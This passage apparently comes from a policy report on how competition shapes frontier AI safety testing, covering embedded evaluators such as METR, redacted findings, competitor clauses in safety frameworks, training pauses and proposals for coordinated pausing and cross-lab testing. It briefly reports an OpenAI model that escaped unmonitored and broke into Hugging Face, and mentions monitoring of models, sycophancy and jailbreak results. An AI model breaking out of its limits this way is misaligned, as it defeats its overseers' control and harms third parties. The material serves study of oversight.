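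Three weeks after that announcement, METR published two assessments based on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

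The private data also showed how a careful public statement can leave out useful doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version of its report that METR had seen. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure but gave readers little indication of how close it was to two.

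### Reasons that come from competition and reasons that don't

Some of developers' reasons for restricting access exist only because they have rivals. Outside testers often work for more than one developer, and Charnock and colleagues noted that these testers could unintentionally carry know-how between companies. Access to log-probabilities can reveal facts about a model's size and design. Anyone who receives a near-final model can also guess that a launch is close, which a rival would like to know. If a tester publishes a worrying result in the week of a launch, customers may choose another company's product.

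Outside testing requires staff time, which is hard to spare partly because of competition. Someone has to set up secure accounts, answer the testers' questions and supervise the work, and the people best able to do this may be the ones finishing the model. A monopolist would have to do the same work but could more easily spare an engineer for a month. Charnock and colleagues suggested a single liaison officer and standard terms, so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a new negotiation.

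Developers would have other reasons to limit access even if they had no competitors. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the developer's safeguards. A dishonest or careless tester with white-box access might make it possible to reconstruct parts of the model. Even black-box access carries some danger, because a helpful-only model will assist an attacker, and a list of weaknesses in the safety filters would help attackers evade them.

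Attackers can also target testers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, METR noticed attackers probing its systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A developer that knew of this could reasonably hesitate to send its most sensitive files to a small nonprofit.

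The law can also limit what a developer shares. Records of how people use a model may contain personal data or customers' trade secrets, which the developer must protect. But the developer could remove those details or let testers read the records on its premises, so the law is a better reason to control access than to refuse it.

Doubts about testers' competence are harder to dismiss. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She added that a tester who examines only the model may miss the effects of the software around it. Limited access causes part of that problem, since outsiders can't test software that the developer doesn't show them. A developer could then cite the resulting mistakes as a reason to give outsiders even less access.

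The two groups of reasons overlap. A thief might pass stolen weights to a rival, and an incompetent test that exaggerates a danger does the most commercial damage just before a launch. A developer can also cite security, which sounds like a better reason, when it wants to keep secrets from competitors.

### How to tell the reasons apart

One way to study why access is limited is to compare what a developer gave the same tester at different times. In February and March 2026, Anthropic shared its most capable internal model and a wide range of private information with METR. In June, when METR tested Mythos 5 before its launch, Anthropic gave it API access and only a small amount of additional information. METR had presumably not become less competent, but the probing of its systems in May may have made Anthropic more cautious. The approaching launch could also explain the difference, as could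 METR's ability to draw on what it had learned in the spring. Anthropic's record of why it offered what it did would help determine the reason.

Embedded access offers a cleaner comparison because the secrets stay on the developer's premises. If security were the main obstacle, working on site should remove much of it. That seems to have happened for what METR's staff can see, and the remaining limits are on what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that might help rivals move faster.

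This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry restricts what the public learns from a safety assessment. It doesn't prove a selfish motive, because Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, and a company with that aim would have a public-spirited reason not to help its rivals go faster. Either way, Anthropic would have much less reason to withhold information if it had no competitors. Anthropic gave other reasons in its October update, writing that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and listing details of computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

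Whether a developer eventually publishes the redacted passages could be further evidence of why it withheld them. The details of how Anthropic sped up its research in October 2026 will probably be of little use to OpenAI in two years. If Anthropic published them then, that would suggest it had been protecting a temporary lead. A method for getting past a safeguard may stay dangerous for much longer, so a company concerned about misuse would keep it secret. Researchers could also check whether developers give less access to testers who work for their rivals, and whether access narrows when a rival is about to launch. They currently lack the records to do either. A short written reason for each refusal would help, even if only the tester could read it.

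### Whether an embedded evaluator can stay independent

An embedded evaluator sees far more than a visiting one, but the developer can still end the arrangement. METR's experience with Anthropic gives some reason for optimism. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In May 2026, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026). METR wrote that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR desks in its offices. METR then questioned the company's position on the early-warning threshold.

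METR publicly criticised Anthropic, its host, and received more access afterwards. This is only one evaluator and one developer, and dropping METR over a critical review would have embarrassed Anthropic because it had just presented embedded evaluators as the first step of its plan for the industry. A developer with less of its reputation at stake might react differently, and testers who lose their access won't have later reports in which to say so. Access can also lapse without a public dispute, as when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI the model beforehand.

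The more serious worry is that an evaluator will soften its criticism without being threatened. METR wrote in its May report that its need for good working relationships had affected both the design of the project, including the option to leave silently, and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, though it stood by everything it published. A careful evaluator might have left out such claims anyway, but outsiders can't tell how many METR would have kept if it hadn't needed those relationships.

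METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. The four rivals probably wouldn't have taken part otherwise, but this makes the exercise much less useful for getting developers to compete on safety. If recruits and customers can't find out which developer has the weakest monitoring, they can't reward the others for doing better.

Accenture has closer commercial ties to its host, Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work and that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet these criteria because it is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. But its consultants use the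 product that its evaluators may have to criticise, and a harsh finding could put at risk both its paid evaluation work and its relationship with Anthropic as a customer.

Even a fearless evaluator would struggle to convince the public without showing its evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to speak of evaluators "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check. The methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control are also unsettled. A financial auditor can give a one-line opinion because others know which rules the auditor applied, but AI evaluators are still partly working out the rules, so other researchers need to see the basis for a judgement before they can correct it. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's November assessment had several plausible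 interpretations. In such a case, a second team with a different view could be more useful than deeper access for the first.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. This protection is useful because it lets readers discount a conclusion accordingly and makes heavy redaction slightly embarrassing. An equivalent rule for departures would require a developer to announce when it ends an evaluator's access and let the evaluator explain why. That would have prevented companies from leaving the May project silently, although some of the four might then have refused to join. The rule would be less effective against a developer that kept the evaluators but answered their questions slowly or left them out of meetings.

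Embedded evaluators can probably keep their main conclusions independent, at least while their host wants a reputation for openness. Pressure from the host is more likely to affect their tone, their choice of comparisons and the evidence they publish. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence. To remove the pressure, the proposal would have to let someone other than the host decide when access ends and which facts are too sensitive to publish.

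## Whether developers cut their own testing to keep up with rivals

Developers' own staff do most of the safety testing, so cutting that work would do more damage than giving outside evaluators like METR or Apollo another short testing window, and it would be harder to notice. The public evidence comes mostly from the companies' written policies and from what they have done after a bad result.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

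A developer pays the whole cost of an evaluation, but much of the benefit goes to the public. Rivals also benefit, because they can copy a published test and because a disaster at one company would hurt the reputation of them all. If an evaluation finds a danger, the developer's safety framework may oblige it to build stronger safeguards and delay the launch, which it would not have to do if the danger went undiscovered.

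An example with invented numbers shows how this can make a worthwhile test unattractive to a developer. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw. Fixing the flaw would cost the developer $30 million, mostly in sales lost during the delay. Left unfixed, the flaw would cause $200 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $20 million. If the developer has promised to fix whatever it finds, its expected gain from the test is 0.1 × (20 − 30) − 1 = −$2 million. For everyone together, including the developer, the expected gain is 0.1 × (200 − 30) − 1 = $16 million.

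Without the promise, the developer would not fix the flaw, because the repair costs more than it saves the company, and the developer would lose only $1 million by running the test. So the promise makes the test useful to the public but doubles the developer's loss to $2 million. The developer would break even if it bore a fifth of the harm.

A company under pressure from rivals can cut its testing without cancelling any tests, by putting less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities and reporting the lower score that results. But the staff who run the tests often care about the answer, and the company would look very bad if it carelessly missed a danger that later materialised.

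### What the companies disclose about their effort

No leading developer appears to publish how many people, how much money or how much computing power it devotes to safety evaluations. The companies do measure such things for other purposes. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents by mid-August.

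The nearest figure for safety work is for monitoring. OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That is a serious expense, but monitoring is meant to catch misconduct while a model works, and a company could pay for excellent monitoring and still test its models poorly.

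According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's earlier testing method specified using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort that attackers would make, because specific methods can become outdated. The new rule may well be better, but people outside the company can't check it against a fixed compute budget.

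Before the same revision, Anthropic admitted that its latest round of testing was three days late, although it had promised to test its models at least every three months. It also admitted that some of the tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated the models. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. The looser rule probably led to better testing. The case shows that a fast schedule can lower the quality of a developer's internal tests, although Anthropic had set this schedule itself.

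OpenAI relied on automation to keep up with more frequent model updates, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires automated tests for every model it covers. Slower "deep dives", which include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, take place when the company's Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. OpenAI seeks independent evaluation of a model's abilities when it thinks the launch warrants it and such evaluation is "available and feasible". A rushed launch could therefore follow the framework without any slow tests.

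OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, saying it didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and added AI self-improvement as a tracked category. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework doesn't bind the company to any mitigation practice.

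### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 several developers released models before telling the public how they had tested them. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model.

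A late model card doesn't prove that the safety tests were late. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety. But people were using the model before outside experts could look for gaps in the testing. Late publication also removes a deadline, since a team that must publish its results on launch day has to finish the tests by then.

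OpenAI has become more consistent about publishing system cards. It published the card for GPT-6.2 on launch day, and it gave a revision of two smaller models its own card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with results on jailbreaks, false statements and whether the models obey restrictions. Anthropic publishes cards with its major launches and adds a wider risk report every three to six months. California has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model since January 2026, which gives Google and xAI a legal reason to publish on time. Competition was at least as intense in 2026 as in 2025, so it doesn't inevitably make disclosure worse, although a card published on time can still describe weak tests.

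### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains the best-known competitor clause. If another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability in one of the tracked areas "without instituting comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI reasoned that such a model would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

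OpenAI set several conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, conclude that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. To avoid what it called a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. But its conditions are fairly demanding, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under it. The clause also lets OpenAI loosen safeguards, not tests. To use it properly, OpenAI would have to do extra testing, because it would need to examine both its own protections and a rival's to show that its own are stronger.

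A less noticed passage in the framework may matter more than the clause. For every model that crosses a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that a rival's carelessness influenced this decision, or to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without invoking the clause.

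The framework has been due for replacement since the summer. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August, it disclosed that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and eleven days later Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December, so outsiders don't know whether it will keep the competitor clause.

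### Similar terms at other developers

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a broader condition. The company wrote that some safeguards would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them, and that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain more careful than its rivals.

Meta's framework may allow something similar. In the text METR quoted in its comparison, Meta sets its thresholds by how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already gave people the same help, Meta could perhaps argue that its own model did not "uniquely enable" one.

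Other companies measure danger against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google's comparable threshold uses a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a model that OpenAI rates High stays High even if a rival releases a dangerous model, and OpenAI would have to say so openly if it changed its safeguards in response. If the baseline moved to include the rival's model, the same OpenAI model could pass the test without any visible change of policy.

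### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

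Version 3.0 made rivals' behavior central to the policy. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others do not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In a statement to Business Insider reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

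Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. It wrote that it had managed its current safeguards alone at reasonable cost, but that the next levels might be impossible to reach without help. The research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need assistance from national security agencies. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

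Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. The commenter argued that they could have written that condition down if they had meant it, so the change was "massive". The exception in the footnote weakens this argument a little. But a reader of the policy's first page would have taken the commitment to be unconditional, and a footnote is a poor way to tell the public about an exception.

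Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because it expected to face the choice of whether to stop, so it could at least explain the change before a particular launch was at stake.

The version that took effect in July 2026 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

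| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models, or close to having them, have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

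The table has no row for a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That case led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, but the company does not promise to delay in it. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, and an earlier update in April had made clear that it remained free to do so.

The policy puts some limits on using rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, must both approve the risk report. When the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on this argument, it must also use the report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public. These rules give people other than the chief executive a chance to object,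 although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

Anthropic also decides when a model counts as highly capable. In July it clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall AI progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without help from AI. The company said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. That is a reasonable aim, but the definition now determines when the policy's strongest promises begin to apply.

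### Three developers and one careless release

The defence of such terms is that a developer that holds back alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. The objection is that if every developer reserves the right to respond to others, one careless release can lead them all to loosen their policies.

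Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, each have a model with good safeguards and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. C then releases a model with poor safeguards and a 10% chance. A and B use their competitor clauses to let the risk from each of their models rise to 5%, which is still half of C's. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year rises from about 3% to 12% after C's release, and to 19% after A and B relax their safeguards.

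| Stage | A | B | C | At least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are careful | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.0% |
| C releases a careless model | 1% | 1% | 10% | 11.8% |
| A loosens its safeguards | 5% | 1% | 10% | 15.4% |
| B does the same | 5% | 5% | 10% | 18.8% |

A could argue that it added less than four percentage points to a risk that was already almost 12%, and B could argue much the same. Together they added seven points, close to C's nine. OpenAI's clause rules out a meaningful increase in the overall risk, so a strict reading might forbid both decisions. But each company judges for itself what is meaningful, and it considers only the risk that it adds.

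The calculation changes if the only danger is a terrorist who can choose among the three models. The terrorist would pick C's, so the risk is 10% however strict A and B are. If A or B stopped work, it would lose customers without making anyone safer. The defence is therefore strong for deliberate misuse of models that anyone can get, but much weaker for accidents. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and poor safeguards at another company would not have made that break-in less harmful.

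One developer's mistake can also lead others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose developer C's safeguards are good but secret, and developer A wrongly concludes that they are poor. If A loosens its own, B and C both have a real example of a weaker rival. OpenAI's requirement to stay above the rival's level stops them from undercutting one another without limit, but all three could end up close to the level that A imagined C had. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

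The argument about handing over the lead works only if the developer that holds back is more careful than the one that overtakes it. Each of the three may believe this about itself, but they can't all be right. The length of the pause also affects how much of its lead a developer would lose, and there is now some evidence about short pauses.

### Launches delayed and training paused

Developers have repeatedly delayed releases because of safety tests. In February 2025, shortly before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a trial suggested that the model might help people make biological weapons. Time magazine reported in 2026 that Anthropic's staff debated the result and held the model back for about ten days until they were satisfied that it was safe. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed an OpenAI model whose weights anyone could download, saying the company needed time for more safety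 tests. OpenAI released it on 5 August. Anthropic went further in 2026 when it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, giving up sales of its most capable model to the general public.

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are the best-documented case. On 7 August, after the Hugging Face break-in and early tests that suggested Astra had Critical hacking ability, the company told Axios it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for about two weeks, reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for release. According to Constantin, it had also put its largest training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training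 for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

This is evidence that competition does not always override safety concerns. The framework was partly responsible, since OpenAI acted on the test result even though it had written the rule and could have reinterpreted it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. After the incident, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. It might have done so earlier if it had spent more on finding out what its models could do.

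The commercial cost appears to have been modest. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, at almost the same time as Anthropic's competing models. A delay of a few weeks while the public is alarmed about a break-in is much easier to accept than a six-month delay that gets no public attention. None of the delays described here lasted long enough to put a developer a generation behind. The evidence also comes from what companies or their staff chose to disclose, and a company is more likely to publicise a pause than a test it skipped.

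Anthropic responded differently that August, saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article noted that the two companies seemed to have switched their usual roles. Anthropic may have been right, since its models and safeguards were different. But OpenAI's pause would have been hard to predict from the two companies' policies a year earlier, because OpenAI's was the one with the prominent competitor clause.

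Pachocki doubted that such decisions could remain rare. In an essay quoted by Kahn, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared a safety standard. He also wanted the companies' frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and governments enforcing them.

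## Whether developers can hold one another to a standard

If all developers delayed their launches equally, none would fall behind the others, so an agreement could give them time for testing that no company would take alone. To survive competition, the agreement would need a common standard for what counts as a proper test and a way to check that each member has met it. A member that broke the agreement would have to lose more than it gained. Every serious rival would also have to take part, since one outsider could win the customers who were waiting for the members' products.

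### When keeping a promise pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described the choice facing two companies, each of which can either keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety ("cooperate") or let it drop ("defect"). Let p be the probability, in one company's view, that the other will cooperate. The company expects a payoff of a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects while the other cooperates, and d if both defect. Cooperating is rational when

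p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Developers are more likely to hold one another to a standard if they trust each other more, gain more from shared caution, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by cutting corners while a rival is careful, or expect more harm if everyone cuts corners.

A hypothetical example shows how checking and punishment work together. Suppose each developer gets 10 if both test fully and 4 if both cut their tests. If only one cuts its tests, it gets 12 and the other gets 0. Without a penalty, each developer does better by cutting its tests, whatever its rival does. Now suppose they agree on a fine of 6 for cutting tests.

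| Breaches that come to light | Expected fine | Trust in the rival needed to keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No amount is enough |
| One in three | 2 | No amount is enough |
| One in two | 3 | More than 50% |
| Two in three | 4 | Any chance that it will cooperate |

Better checks can make up for a lack of trust between developers. But while rivals can count the days in a testing window, they can't easily check how much effort went into eliciting a model's capabilities. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it, and that a company may fall short unintentionally.

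Developers can sustain a shared standard more easily when they compete repeatedly, because a company that cheats today can expect its rivals to do the same next time. Developers that launch models every few weeks have many chances to reward or punish one another. But if progress becomes so fast that one model could decide the outcome of the competition, the threat of losing future cooperation does little to deter cheating.

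Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them, and people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggested that this is because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions, whereas Responsible Care has no such agreement.

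### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a five-step scheme for developers to respond together to a bad test result.

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
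3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one it failed.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
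|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

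They thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and that governments should eventually make pausing compulsory. A company can often break a contract, pay the damages and carry on, which it could not do with a law.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra. This was close to a trial of the voluntary version, except that the other developers didn't pause. Anthropic decided that its own models didn't need a pause, but under the mutual-auditor version the decision would not have been Anthropic's to make.

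When developers pause together, the one that found the danger loses less, because its rivals can't overtake it in the meantime. It therefore has less reason to avoid looking for dangers. But companies that failed no test also have to stop, and they would have a strong incentive to argue that their models were not "similar", a term that Alaga and Schuett left undefined, along with the threshold for failing. A leader might also misuse the rule by triggering a pause to hold back its competitors, and a company that had fallen behind might trigger one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hoped that transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers would discourage such misuse.

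The scheme adds time after a failed test but does not lengthen the testing beforehand. A mutual auditor would probably widen access, since it would see every participant's models. The threat of a pause would also give developers a reason to spend more on safety research or, less helpfully, to train models to pass the auditor's tests.

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, would find it hard to join a pause. Nobody can restrict access to a model once others have downloaded it, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participants to stop releasing the weights of frontier models. They thought people exaggerated the danger of China catching up during a pause, because pauses would be short, American export controls limited the chips that Chinese companies could buy, and fear of their government's reaction gave those companies less reason to build frontier models. That last reason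 no longer holds because several Chinese companies now build very capable models. A pause among American developers alone can therefore last only about as long as their lead.

### Rivals as testers

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried a more modest form of cooperation. In June and July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both used the ordinary API, with some external safeguards relaxed so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. Each company published a report in late August.

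Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better in most of its tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including work on biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of the questions and got more wrong. The Claude models were better at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.

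Both companies reported weaknesses in their own models, so these results were not simply advertising. A rival also has skilled staff and plenty of computing power for testing, and it depends less on the developer's goodwill than a small nonprofit does. But it benefits from bad news about a competitor, and tests it built around its own models may miss faults particular to another company's.

The exercise could not delay a launch or lengthen the testing before one, because all the models were already in use. Either company could stop at any time, and the two companies don't appear to have published a second round. Relations were tense even during the first. Before the reports came out, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of service. It promised to keep allowing access for safety tests.

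*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, proposed that rivals test one another's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and added "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". If the developers agreed to wait for the results, testers would have wider access to models and more time to test them, and some of the industry's best-equipped teams would be working on safety. Competitors would also see what a company was about to launch, and could collect the model's answers to train their own models. The proposal doesn't appear to have led to an agreement, and it wouldn't stop a company from withdrawing when it had something to hide.

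This proposal would bring Chinese companies into American developers' testing more directly than any other, so it may be the hardest to carry out. Anthropic had suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with American export controls, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A government that restricts finished models is unlikely to let Chinese competitors examine unfinished ones. For open-weight models, access is a problem only before release. Afterwards, any rival can test them, retrain them and study their internal workings without permission, but nobody can withdraw the copies if testing shows that they are dangerous.

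### A statement and a standards body

The staff petition "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked for "technical and governance tools" that the world could use if it ever needed a slowdown. It didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted an early estimate of where most of the letter's signatures came from. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The estimate is rough because it relied on LinkedIn headcounts. Senior people signed at higher rates, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, while xAI was conspicuously absent.

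The statement by itself doesn't lengthen a test, give anyone access to a model or commit any money, and no developer has joined anything that it could later leave. The statement does contribute to trust. Askell and colleagues argued that cooperation may depend on each side knowing that the other shares its concern, and more than a thousand employees of rival companies have now put this in writing. The statement is also vague enough for people with very different views to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, told readers that it was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and right, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. The statement calls for international tools, which leaves room for China, but it doesn't require any Chinese company or official to do anything.

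Earlier that month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. By mid-September, according to Rubio-Licht, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks had begun before that month's alarm over AI safety.

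Such a body could improve testing by setting a minimum testing window and requiring every member to give testers the same access. It could also pay for tests from membership fees, so that a developer could not save money by choosing a cheaper tester. Whether it did any of this would depend on rules that its founders had not published.

FINRA's strength comes largely from the law behind it. A stockbroker who deals with the public generally has to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. An AI developer could resign from a voluntary equivalent after a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wanted measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to the people affected, and an obligation to fix what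 testers find.

A US-led body would also have little power over Chinese developers. American law could require companies to get the body's approval before selling a model in the United States, which would give Chinese companies that want American customers a reason to submit to its tests. The requirement would have much less effect on models that people can download from abroad.

### Limits on capability

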